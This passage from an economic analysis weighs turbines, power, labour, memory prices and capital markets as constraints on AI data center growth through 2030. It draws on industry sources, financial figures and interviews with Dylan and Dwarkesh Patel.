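| Small and aircraft-derived turbines | 23 GW, rising to 31 GW in 2030 | Up to 5 years | $1,500–3,500 | 30–50% |
| Reciprocating engines | 10–20 GW | 1–3 years | $1,500–3,500 | 30–50% |
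| Fuel cells | About 5 GW | Months | Up to $3,500 | 70% or more |
| Solar with batteries | Hundreds of GW of panels | 1–3 years | $6,000 for steady supply | Under 5% |
| Reactor restarts | About 2 GW in total | 3–5 years | About $2,000 | Most |
| New reactors | A few GW outside China | 10 years or more | About $15,000 | Very little by 2030 |

AI's share of large turbines is hard to measure because utilities buy most of them and sell the electricity to data centers. Penrod (2026), in *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*, reports that utilities and independent power producers placed 94% of Mitsubishi's turbine orders in 2024 and 2025. The IEA's forecast for 2030 implies about 22 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year, which would take a third of today's turbine output if gas supplied all of it.

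### Turbine order books

Customers are ordering gas turbines faster than factories can make them. The head of Mitsubishi's US business expects world demand to exceed 100 gigawatts again in 2026, according to ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高*. If factories produce 67 gigawatts, a third of those orders would be added to the backlog. S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026) gives only 51 gigawatts of orders for 2025, perhaps because it covers a smaller market or leaves out reservations.

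| Company | Orders | Expansion plan |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | At least 130 GW by the end of 2026, including reservations | 20 GW a year in 2026, 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | Nearly 70 GW in mid-2026 | $1 billion investment; factories running around the clock |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW of large turbines in mid-2026 | Twice its fiscal 2024 capacity by fiscal 2030 |
| Bloom Energy (fuel cells) | Growing faster than revenue | Nearly 5 GW a year, with further expansion under way |

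GE Vernova's total rose from 46 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 83 a year later, Renewable Energy Industry reports. The forecast of 130 comes from dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger*, and the production targets come from Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). The total includes paid reservations for places in the production queue. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* quotes chief executive Scott Strazik as expecting at least 150 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which would fill the company's factories through 2032. This fits the production plan, under which output from 2028 through 2032 would be about 140 gigawatts.

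Siemens Energy booked 15 gigawatts of gas turbine orders in a single quarter and quotes lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Mitsubishi's backlog of large-frame gas turbines has reached 35 gigawatts (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). A Mitsubishi executive said the industry's delivery times are five years (S&P Global, 2026, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*). Smaller turbines aren't always quicker to get. Kawasaki's chairman told Nikkei that orders for its small and medium models stretch about five years ahead.

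Bloom has expanded much faster. In October 2025 it planned to reach 2 gigawatts of annual capacity by the end of 2026, according to Bleeker's *Bloom Energy (NYSE: BE) Just Jumped 18% After Earnings* (2025). A year later it was approaching 5 gigawatts, after spending only $231 million on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bloom Energy Stock Slides 11% Even After Revenue Soars 138%*. Its shipments are probably much lower, because product revenue was just over $1 billion in the third quarter, which would be about 1.3 gigawatts a year if it charges $3,000 a kilowatt. *Bloom Energy-Aktie mit Verlusten* adds that the company is already enlarging its site in Fremont, California, but has given no timetable for going beyond 5 gigawatts.

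### Why turbine makers expand cautiously

AllMind's *AI ignites U.S. electricity demand* traces the turbine makers' restraint to the early 2000s, when a boom in US gas plants ended in a bust. Demand for turbines then stayed low for years, averaging 30 gigawatts a year worldwide in the decade before COVID-19. A Siemens Energy executive told S&P Global that the US market for large turbines in 2022 was a single unit. If demand returned to 30 gigawatts after the industry had reached its planned capacity of 102 gigawatts a year, 70% of that capacity would be idle.

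Gas turbine makers are therefore trying to get more from their existing factories. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its plants by mid-2026 and expected to reach 400 by the end of the year. New machines take six to twelve months to reach their planned output. Mitsubishi reviewed more than 1,000 production steps and expects 30% more output with little extra investment, according to ServerNews' *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries модернизирует производство газовых турбин*. Siemens Energy, meanwhile, plans to buy back €9 billion of its shares by 2030, as *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* reports.

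An increase from 67 to 102 gigawatts over four years is growth of 1.11x a year. S&P Global expects an increase of only about 30% by 2030, or 1.07x a year. Parts suppliers may also fall behind. Renewable Energy Industry identifies turbine blades as a bottleneck, and Megaproject (2025) reports that airlines compete with power companies for parts used in aircraft-derived turbines.

### What expensive power adds to the cost of a chip

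In the interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel put the cost of a combined-cycle plant at $1,500 a kilowatt. Dylan Patel replied that AI companies could pay as much as $3,500 a kilowatt for other kinds of generation, because this would add only a few cents to the hourly cost of a GPU.

An H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the rest of the site, so spending an extra $2,000 per kilowatt on generation adds $3,400 to the investment per chip. At 10% interest, repaying that over 20 years costs $399 a year, or 4.6 cents an hour. Repaying it over five years, in case the generator has no use after the chip wears out, costs 10 cents an hour. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, so the extra spending raises that cost by 3–7%.

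A utility would find the same increase much harder to absorb. Spread over 20 years, it would add 2.7 cents to each kilowatt-hour from a plant that always ran at full power. That is a third of an 8-cent electricity price.

A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. If it installs 50% more capacity than it uses, at $3,500 a kilowatt repaid over five years, the extra cost rises to 19 cents an hour. A generator that burns 50% more gas than a combined-cycle plant would add about 2 cents at a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units. The total would be about 15% of the H100's hourly cost, which is noticeable but affordable for a company short of chips.

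The upfront investment is also substantial, even though the hourly cost is only a few cents. At $3,500 a kilowatt, generating capacity for a B300 costs $12,000, compared with $43,000 for the chip. In 2024, Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the power infrastructure for a large training run would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs.

Still, AI companies can outbid almost anyone, though they are short of time. The highest H100 rents Patel has seen are a dollar an hour above cost. Over five years at 10% interest, that margin would cover an extra $19,500 per kilowatt, more than a new nuclear plant costs.

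Some buyers have already used this advantage. Patel says companies that foresaw the shortage bought turbine capacity early and can now charge a premium for it. Part of Google's 2026 capital spending went to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. The investment company SoftBank has paid GE Vernova more than half the price of almost 8 gigawatts of equipment for one site in Ohio, though shipments won't rise much until 2028. Until factories expand, each turbine an AI company buys at a higher price leaves one fewer for other customers.

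Mitsubishi's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, thinks the cost of off-grid power will drive data centers back to utilities. His company sells mostly to utilities, so it would benefit if they did. Ito could be right about established sites and Patel about new ones, since a developer can start with on-site generators and keep them as backup once the site is connected to the grid.

### Pipelines, permits, transformers and local opposition

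A combined-cycle plant burns about 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to generate one gigawatt. Fifty gigawatts would use roughly 7% of US gas production, so getting gas to the site is a harder problem than producing enough of it. Many existing pipelines have no room for another large customer, and a new pipeline needs land rights along its whole route. Developers can avoid part of this problem by building near gas fields or major pipelines. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to get up to 2.5 gigawatts for a new data center from the oil company Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1.

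Gas generators also need air pollution permits. Patel considers these a challenge but says that the Trump administration has made them easier to get and that Texas has fewer obstacles than most places. Elon Musk's xAI met more resistance in Memphis and built a power plant across the state border. Rhein-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden* reports that even Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, questions whether some on-site installations make sense given their noise and pollution.

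On-site plants still need transformers, because generators and servers run at different voltages. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* says lead times for large transformers have grown from months to years. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030, or about 11% a year, which is no faster than the growth in turbines.

Local opposition can stop a project that already has its equipment. Data centers became an issue in the 2026 US midterm elections, and ITHome reports frequent delays and changes to construction plans. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* cites an April Bloomberg finding that a third to half of the US data centers planned for 2026 would probably be delayed or canceled. Bruch said after the elections that he saw no major new resistance. He sells equipment to these projects, but his order book gives his view some support.

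### Construction workers

The data center that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will use 1.2 gigawatts and has employed about 5,000 people, possibly at its peak. That is about 4,200 workers per gigawatt. The number of workers needed at any one time also depends on how long each site takes:

workers = 4,200 × gigawatts added per year × years per site

| New capacity per year | Workers, if a site takes one year | Workers, if a site takes two years |
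|---|---|---|
| 20 GW | 84,000 | 168,000 |
| 50 GW | 210,000 | 420,000 |
| 100 GW | 420,000 | 840,000 |
| 200 GW | 840,000 | 1.7 million |

The United States has around 800,000 electricians and millions of construction workers, according to Dwarkesh Patel. Building 20 gigawatts a year is manageable, but building 200 would disrupt the whole construction industry. The table may overstate how many workers are needed to build data centers, because it applies what was probably Abilene's peak workforce to the whole construction period. But it leaves out the people who build power plants, transmission lines and pipelines.

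Dylan Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. He thinks developers will respond by moving work into factories, mainly in Asia. A factory could ship a 2-megawatt power unit, or a row of servers with its cooling and cables already installed, leaving fewer connections to make on site. If this halved the number of workers needed per gigawatt, the same workforce could build twice as much capacity.

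### China and the Gulf states

China adds about ten times as much generating capacity a year as the United States.

| Region | Approximate capacity added in 2025 | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| China | 540 GW | Solar, wind and coal |
| United States | 53 GW, including batteries | Solar and batteries |
| Gulf states | Around 10 GW (rough estimate) | Gas and solar |

These totals overstate China's advantage because solar panels there produce, on average, only about an eighth of their maximum output. China's electricity use also rose by about 5% in 2025, or some 55 gigawatts of average demand, which takes up much of the new supply. Even so, China could easily supply a few more gigawatts for AI. Huawei's planned output for 2026, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, would need less than 3 gigawatts even if each one used 3 kilowatts. China's AI growth therefore depends much more on chips than on power.

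The Gulf states have cheap gas, strong sunlight and money to invest, and Abu Dhabi plans a 5-gigawatt AI campus. But they need US permission to import the best chips, and they order turbines from the same makers as American utilities. By Patel's count, more than 70% of AI data center capacity is still in the United States. Renewable Energy Industry reports that US gas plants under construction at the start of 2026 totaled over 29 gigawatts, more than twice as much as a year earlier, with another 159 gigawatts in development.

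### Data centers in orbit

Musk wants to put AI chips in space, where solar panels can work almost without interruption and nobody needs a local permit. He argues that permits will make it impossible to build hundreds of gigawatts on Earth. Patel replies that power is too small a part of a chip's cost to justify the move. If electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, getting it free would save about 14 cents an hour on an H100, or a tenth of its total cost, before paying for the launch. Repairs would be a bigger problem. Around 15% of newly installed Blackwell chips need attention, and a satellite operator couldn't plug a chip back in or return it to the maker, as a technician on Earth can. Orbital data centers would also need the same scarce processors and memory as those on Earth. They would make more sense if local opposition blocked most sites on Earth, but Patel doesn't expect them this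 decade.

### Power available to AI in 2028 and 2030

The following estimate combines the turbine forecasts with the AI shares above. It assumes that AI gets 25–40% of all gas turbines in 2028 and 30–45% in 2030, and that makers of engines and fuel cells roughly double their deliveries to AI between those years. It converts generating capacity into IT capacity by dividing by 1.5, to allow for cooling, losses and spare plants. It also assumes that US data centers use the grid's 76 gigawatts of spare capacity over five to seven years.

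| Gigawatts added per year | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 20–32 | 26–46 |
| Engines and fuel cells | 5–12 | 10–25 |
| Solar with batteries, and nuclear | 2–6 | 4–9 |
| All new generation for AI | 27–50 | 40–80 |
| IT capacity from new generation | 18–33 | 27–53 |
| IT capacity from spare grid power | 8–12 | 8–12 |
| Total IT capacity | 26–45 | 35–65 |

In early 2026, Patel put annual additions of IT capacity at 20 to 30 gigawatts. Starting from 25 gigawatts, the power available for new AI sites would grow 1.1x to 1.3x a year through 2030. Total AI capacity would grow faster, at about 1.4x to 1.5x a year, slowing to about 1.3x or 1.4x by 2030.

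Patel is more optimistic. He says engines, small turbines, fuel cells and solar power will each supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade, and hundreds of gigawatts combined. But these figures appear to be totals over several years. The high case above also adds more than 200 gigawatts of generation between 2027 and 2030, yet in 2030 it could power only a third of the chips made at his ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year.

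Growth of 1.4x to 1.5x would be a sharp slowdown. SemiAnalysis had forecast that US AI power demand would rise from about 3 gigawatts in 2023 to over 28 in 2026, or 2.1x a year, and it says in Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, that the forecast has proved accurate. Keeping up that pace would require AI companies to take most of the world's turbines, or makers of engines, fuel cells and batteries to expand much faster than turbine makers plan to.

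## Capital for data centers

Patel estimates that AI capacity costs $50 billion per gigawatt. He expected the world to add 20 to 30 gigawatts in 2026, which would cost $1–1.5 trillion at that price. Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their share with the cash their businesses earned. In the third quarter of 2026, the four biggest buyers together spent more than their businesses earned in cash, so further growth also depends on lenders and shareholders.

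### What a gigawatt costs

In June 2026, analysts at the research firm Bernstein estimated that one rack of 72 Rubin GPUs costs about $9.1 million in parts and draws 220 kilowatts. Racks use about 78% of a site's electricity, so a one-gigawatt site can power 3,557 of them. The table shows the parts costs listed in Wallstreetcn's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (2026), multiplied by 3,557.

| Item | One rack | One gigawatt |
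|---|---|---|
| Processors | $4.1 million | $14.7 billion |
| Memory and storage | $3.2 million | $11.4 billion |
| Networking | $1.3 million | $4.5 billion |
| Cooling, power supply and other rack parts | $0.5 million | $1.7 billion |
| Land, building, and the site's power and cooling equipment | | $15 billion |
| Total | $9.1 million | $47.3 billion |

In an earlier Bernstein estimate (*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*), generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total cost, transformers 5%, and the systems that bridge short power cuts 4%. A site that has to build its own power plant at $3,500 a kilowatt would pay at least $3.5 billion per gigawatt.

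Other estimates range widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. In October, Bernstein published lower figures of $34.6–39.5 billion depending on the type of chip, with Rubin the most expensive, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). In June, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that the cost had risen from $20–30 billion to $50–60 billion and would soon reach $80–100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026). By October he was using $50 billion again. The estimates differ partly because of memory prices and partly because some count only the servers' power in a gigawatt, while others count the whole site's. Patel's $50 billion is a reasonable middle value.

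### Replacing worn-out chips

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years it stays useful. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, quotes Alphabet as saying that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years and its data centers 7 to 40. If the computing hardware in Bernstein's gigawatt lasts six years and everything else lasts 20, depreciation is

$32.3 billion / 6 + $15 billion / 20 ≈ $6.1 billion a year

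That is almost five times the electricity bill, which Bernstein puts at $1.3 billion even at a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The investor Michael Burry thinks GPUs last three years or less, because each new generation does so much more work per dollar. Depreciation would then be $11.5 billion a year. Patel agrees that this would happen if chips were plentiful. He says an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would then rent for $1 in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027. But he argues that while chips are scarce, the rent depends on what a chip can produce, and better models make old chips more productive. The rise in H100 rents in 2026 supports Patel, though his argument may hold only while the shortage lasts.

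| AI capacity | Yearly replacement cost, six-year chips | Yearly replacement cost, three-year chips |
|---|---|---|
| 30 GW (start of 2026) | $180 billion | $350 billion |
| 100 GW | $610 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 200 GW | $1.2 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

If chips last six years, those bought in 2026 won't need replacing until about 2032, so nearly all current spending adds capacity. But if spending leveled off at $1 trillion a year, all of it would eventually go to maintaining about 160 gigawatts of capacity.

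### Spending by the largest buyers

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald notes that this was 84% of their spending for all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Tom's Hardware reports a 2025 total of $410 billion.

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
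| 2024 | $250 billion | |
| 2025 | $410 billion | 1.6x |
| 2026 (company guidance) | $720–740 billion | 1.8x |
| 2027 (outside forecasts) | $1–1.16 trillion | 1.4x–1.6x |

Spending therefore grew about 1.7x a year between 2024 and 2026. For 2027, Amazon says it will spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given an official figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars. Bank of America made the upper forecast, reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Nvidia's Colette Kress expects $1.3 trillion from the five largest cloud companies, according to *Nvidia kassiert 60 Milliarden Dollar von den Hyperscalern* (2026), but Nvidia would receive much of that money.

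Guidance for 2026 started at about $640 billion in January and reached $720–745 billion in July. It fell slightly in October, when Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity, not because it was short of money.

Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* reports that SpaceX, which now includes xAI, plans to raise its capital spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and then fall, according to UDN.

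### How much of the increase is higher prices

According to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026), Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, named higher memory and storage costs as one reason the company's spending will accelerate in the first half of 2027. She didn't say how much these costs would add.

Patel estimates that memory takes about 30% of the four companies' 2026 spending. Thirty percent of their $730 billion in spending is about $220 billion. If memory prices doubled between 2025 and 2026, the same memory would have cost about $110 billion at 2025 prices.

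| Rise in memory prices, 2025 to 2026 | 2026 spending at 2025 memory prices | Growth after removing the price rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | $660 billion | 1.6x |
| 2x | $620 billion | 1.5x |
| 3x | $580 billion | 1.4x |

The middle row seems the most plausible, because ordinary DRAM more than doubled in price while HBM contracts adjusted later. On that assumption, higher memory prices account for about a third of the increase in spending in 2026, and they will probably push up spending again in 2027. Bernstein expects HBM4 to rise from about $17 a gigabyte to $53, which would add $2.7 billion to the cost of a gigawatt of Rubin racks.

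Better chips reduce the capital needed for a given amount of computing power. The price of an H100-equivalent fell by about a third in the three years between the H100 and the B300, so computing power per dollar rose about 1.14x a year. Rubin should bring a faster gain. Bernstein estimates that a Rubin rack provides 3.5 times the arithmetic of a Blackwell rack and costs only 14% more, according to 許, in *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*. Epoch AI's agentic measure gives a smaller gain of about 2.2x per chip. With that gain and a 14% higher cost, computing power per dollar would almost double in about two years, or grow 1.4x a year. A reasonable range for the growth in computing power per dollar is therefore 1.14x to 1.4x a year.

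### Cash flow and bonds

In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four largest buyers had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more cash on operations and capital projects than their businesses brought in.

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | 2026 spending guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | –$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | –$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
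| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | –$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Over the previous twelve months, the four companies still had $62 billion left after capital spending, 70% less than a year earlier. Bank of America forecasts that their capital spending will reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations bring in. Their operations would therefore bring in about $1 trillion, enough to build 20 gigawatts of data centers at $50 billion per gigawatt.

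Bonds cover much of the funding gap for data centers. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports that companies had issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by the start of December. The large cloud companies borrowed $279 billion of that, more than 2.5 times what they borrowed in all of 2025.

Lenders have started to charge more, mainly to weaker borrowers. A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays over a safe benchmark. In the three months to December, the median spread rose by only 0.15 percentage points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It rose by 1.18 points for data center projects and 1.78 points for Oracle, whose debt is large compared with the cash it generates. UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech's AI debt more closely* cites a fund manager who says Oracle and SpaceX bonds trade as if their credit ratings were well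 below the official ones.

The four largest buyers can therefore still borrow cheaply. The strain falls on the specialized cloud companies and developers that build data centers for them and for the AI labs.

### Private credit, leases and supplier financing

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, expects to pay 7–7.5% on a loan secured by its Nvidia chips, far less than the yield of around 17.5% on its unsecured bonds in early December. The loan would cover more than 90% of the related capital spending. The company plans to avoid issuing more unsecured bonds at rates around 17.5% through 2027.

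The interest rate can decide whether a new data center makes money. Suppose an operator borrows the full $47.3 billion for one gigawatt and repays the part for computing hardware over five years and the rest over 20. The payments come to $9.3 billion a year at 7% interest and $12.9 billion at 17.5%. Electricity adds $1.3 billion a year in both cases. Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, in an interview, put the rent for a gigawatt at $10–13 billion a year. At that rent, the operator could make a profit at 7% but would lose money at 17.5%.

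Construction delays make borrowing even harder, because the developer owes interest on a building that earns no revenue. S&P Global lowered its rating of Edged Compute's bonds after late power lines pushed the opening of a Chicago data center into 2028. A shortage of electricity can therefore make it harder to raise capital.

Leases let a company use a data center without paying for it up front. Meta will own 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors will fund the rest, and Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. SpaceX has agreed to lease $40 billion of chips and servers through the investment firm Apollo, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Capital spending figures leave out some of these deals until the leases begin. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $152 billion of leases that hadn't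 started and similar obligations, plus $924 billion of future purchase commitments.

Suppliers also finance their customers. Broadcom has agreed to back Anthropic's leases of its chips and equipment, so it might have to pay if Anthropic can't. Investors have noticed the risk, and Broadcom's bonds have the highest median spread of the five large chipmakers that Reuters examined. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are also supporting a planned $95 billion share sale by Meta.

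Such deals let customers buy sooner, but they concentrate risk. If AI revenue falls short of expectations, a chipmaker loses sales at the same time as it loses money on the customers it has financed.

### Share sales and AI revenue

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 was the largest ever. The offering raised $81.3 billion (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). The company also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). About $2 billion of the total went to the founders for their own shares. The remaining $105 billion would build only two gigawatts of data center capacity, or rent eight to ten gigawatts for a year.

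SpaceX raised about $86 billion in June, and Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities. Investors were becoming more cautious. The Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, and Alphabet's shares lost 13% after its third-quarter results. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027.

In the long run, AI revenue has to repay the capital invested in data centers. The figures in Anthropic's prospectus are the best public evidence of how fast that revenue is growing.

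| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $4.6 billion | From annual accounts, which US rules require an auditor to check |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Interim figure, normally unaudited |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | Interim figure, normally unaudited |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was therefore $16.9 billion, more than in the whole first half. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half at $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, compared with 201% a year earlier. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million over the six months, but made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter.

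Anthropic thus earned $1.82 for each dollar it spent on computing. If a gigawatt rents for $10–13 billion a year, Anthropic's annual revenue was $18–24 billion per gigawatt. Huang claims a one-gigawatt site can bring in about $40 billion a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. His figure may describe a site used only to serve customers, while Anthropic also uses its chips for training and research.

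Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its revenue. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times count of up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* gives about $900 billion. Some of the agreements are conditional, so the final bill could be lower. Over ten years, $900 billion would average $90 billion a year, compared with third-quarter revenue running at $68 billion a year. Anthropic can afford the commitments if its revenue keeps rising quickly, but not if it stays at its present level.

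### The $10 trillion ceiling

Reaching Patel's 200-gigawatt ceiling would cost $10 trillion a year, or about 8% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. If world output grows 5% a year in dollars, the share would be about 7% in 2030.

The next table estimates how much outside money each growth rate would require, starting from capital spending of $725 billion in 2026. It assumes that the largest buyers earn $1 trillion in cash from operations in 2027 and that this grows 20% a year, in line with the recent growth of big technology companies' revenue.

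| Annual growth in spending | Spending in 2030 | New capacity at $50 billion per GW | Share of world output | Outside money needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | $2.1 trillion | 41 GW | 1.4% | $0.3 trillion |
| 1.5x | $3.7 trillion | 73 GW | 2.5% | $1.9 trillion |
| 1.7x | $6.1 trillion | 121 GW | 4% | $4.3 trillion |
| 1.93x | $10 trillion | 200 GW | 7% | $8.3 trillion |

AI-related bonds and the two big stock market listings raised about $700 billion in 2026. The planned sales by Alphabet and Meta would bring that to almost $900 billion. Growth of 1.5x a year would require roughly two to three times as much outside money in 2030, and growth of 1.7x would require five or six times as much.

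AI developers would also need more revenue to rent the new capacity. At current rents, the 121 gigawatts added in 2030 in the 1.7x case would cost them $1.2–1.6 trillion a year. If they earned $1.82 for each dollar spent on computing, as Anthropic did, they would need an additional $2.2–2.9 trillion in yearly revenue, or 1.5–2% of world output, for the capacity added in that year alone.

These figures are rough because the four companies also spend on warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and the total leaves out other buyers of AI chips. The figures also depend on the cost of a gigawatt. At Huang's figure of $80–100 billion, $6.1 trillion would pay for only 60 to 75 gigawatts, although each gigawatt would probably contain more computing power.

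### Why longer lead times could slow growth

Epoch AI argues that investment will slow even if AI remains promising. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in computing would earn, and a mistake on that scale would be extremely expensive. Investors will therefore prefer to expand computing perhaps tenfold at a time, deploying the resulting models and checking the returns before paying for the next step. Each step takes longer than the last because larger projects depend on slower parts of the supply chain.

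| Investment by one lab | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

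If each tenfold increase in investment takes L years from decision to results, investment grows by a factor of 10^(1/L) a year. That is 2.2x if L is three, 1.8x if it is four and 1.6x if it is five.

Epoch AI estimated that lead times grow by about a year with every tenfold increase in compute. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Labs could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by giving training a bigger share of their chips, but this would leave fewer chips for AI researchers.

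So far, growth has been faster than this argument predicts. According to Patel, OpenAI's data center capacity grew from 0.6 to 2 gigawatts in 2025 and was heading for more than 6 in 2026 and 12 in 2027. Twelve gigawatts would cost $600 billion to build, so the cost of OpenAI's capacity could pass a trillion dollars well before 2035 even if its growth slowed sharply. OpenAI rents most of this capacity, so other companies have to raise the money to build it.

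The stepwise part of the argument is weaker, because companies haven't waited for results. Anthropic and Alphabet have each committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of future purchases. Lead times have proved to be a real limit. Deliveries to Microsoft were late, and the queues for turbines and fabs are long. Lenders may also be starting to behave as Epoch AI expected, since they now charge much more for projects whose revenue is years away.

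Epoch AI accepts that the delay could be half as long as it estimated. Better forecasts of revenue from AI models would let investors commit sooner. Developers can also shorten construction, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. A government program could pay for several steps at once.

### The case for faster investment

High returns could attract far more money than companies are spending now. Epoch AI mentions an economic model called GATE, in which the best amount to invest in AI today would be $25 trillion. Epoch AI calls this result dubious, and the model leaves out most of the delays in the table above.

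Dwarkesh Patel argues that capital would stop being the limit if AI became good enough at human work. An H100 costs about $12,000 a year to own and run. If one could do the work of a person who produces $100,000 of value a year, it would return about eight times its cost. Companies would then keep buying chips, even at much higher prices, until something else ran out or competition drove down the price of the work.

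No one has shown that a single H100 can replace a skilled worker, and Dwarkesh Patel calls the comparison between chips and brains "hand wave-y". But investors don't need returns nearly as high as such a replacement would bring. At $18–24 billion of revenue per gigawatt, an AI developer that rents computing for $10–13 billion has $8–11 billion left for staff, other costs and profit. The main question for investors is whether revenue per gigawatt will stay this high as capacity multiplies. A shortage of tokens keeps it high today. After a large expansion, it would depend on how much customers buy at lower prices, and cheaper open models could take some of the sales.

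If AI revenue keeps growing but lenders stay selective, capital spending will probably grow 1.3x to 1.5x a year through 2030. Because each dollar will also buy more computing power, the amount of AI compute sold annually could then grow about 1.5x to 2.1x a year. Sustaining 1.7x growth in spending would probably require several companies to have revenue like Anthropic's.

### Railways, electricity and telecoms

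In the first quarter of 2026, investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US output, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Historical comparisons are rough because estimates count different things. Railway construction peaked at about 7% of British output in 1847. US investment in electric power in the 1920s and in telecoms around 2000 probably peaked at 1–2% of output.

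Relative to economic output, the AI boom is now about as large as the telecoms boom but still much smaller than Britain's railway boom. Spending $10 trillion a year would take about the same share of world output as the railways took of Britain's. The burden on the United States could be heavier. If 70% of the $6.1 trillion in the 1.7x case went to American sites, that spending would equal about 11% of US output in 2030, although much of it would pay for imported chips.

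The railway and telecoms booms both ended in crashes, but the tracks and cables remained useful for decades, and later owners bought many of them cheaply. Investors in AI data centers have much less time to earn a return, because about two thirds of the money spent on a gigawatt of capacity goes into hardware that lasts around six years. A long pause in investment would therefore shrink the stock of computing power, not just stop its growth.

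## Which input binds first

Suppliers and analysts disagree about whether chips, memory, electricity or money is the binding constraint on AI computing, partly because they have different years or regions in mind.

### Inputs in fixed proportions

An AI data center needs processors, memory, power and money in roughly fixed proportions. A surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another, so

new capacity = min(capacity the chips allow, capacity the memory allows, capacity the power allows, capacity the money allows)

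The table uses Patel's requirements for one gigawatt of Rubin chips, with invented figures for the available supply.

| Input | Needed per gigawatt | Available in a year | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | 55,000 | 1.65 million | 30 GW |
| DRAM wafers | 170,000 | 3.4 million | 20 GW |
| Site power | 1.3 GW | 32.5 GW | 25 GW |
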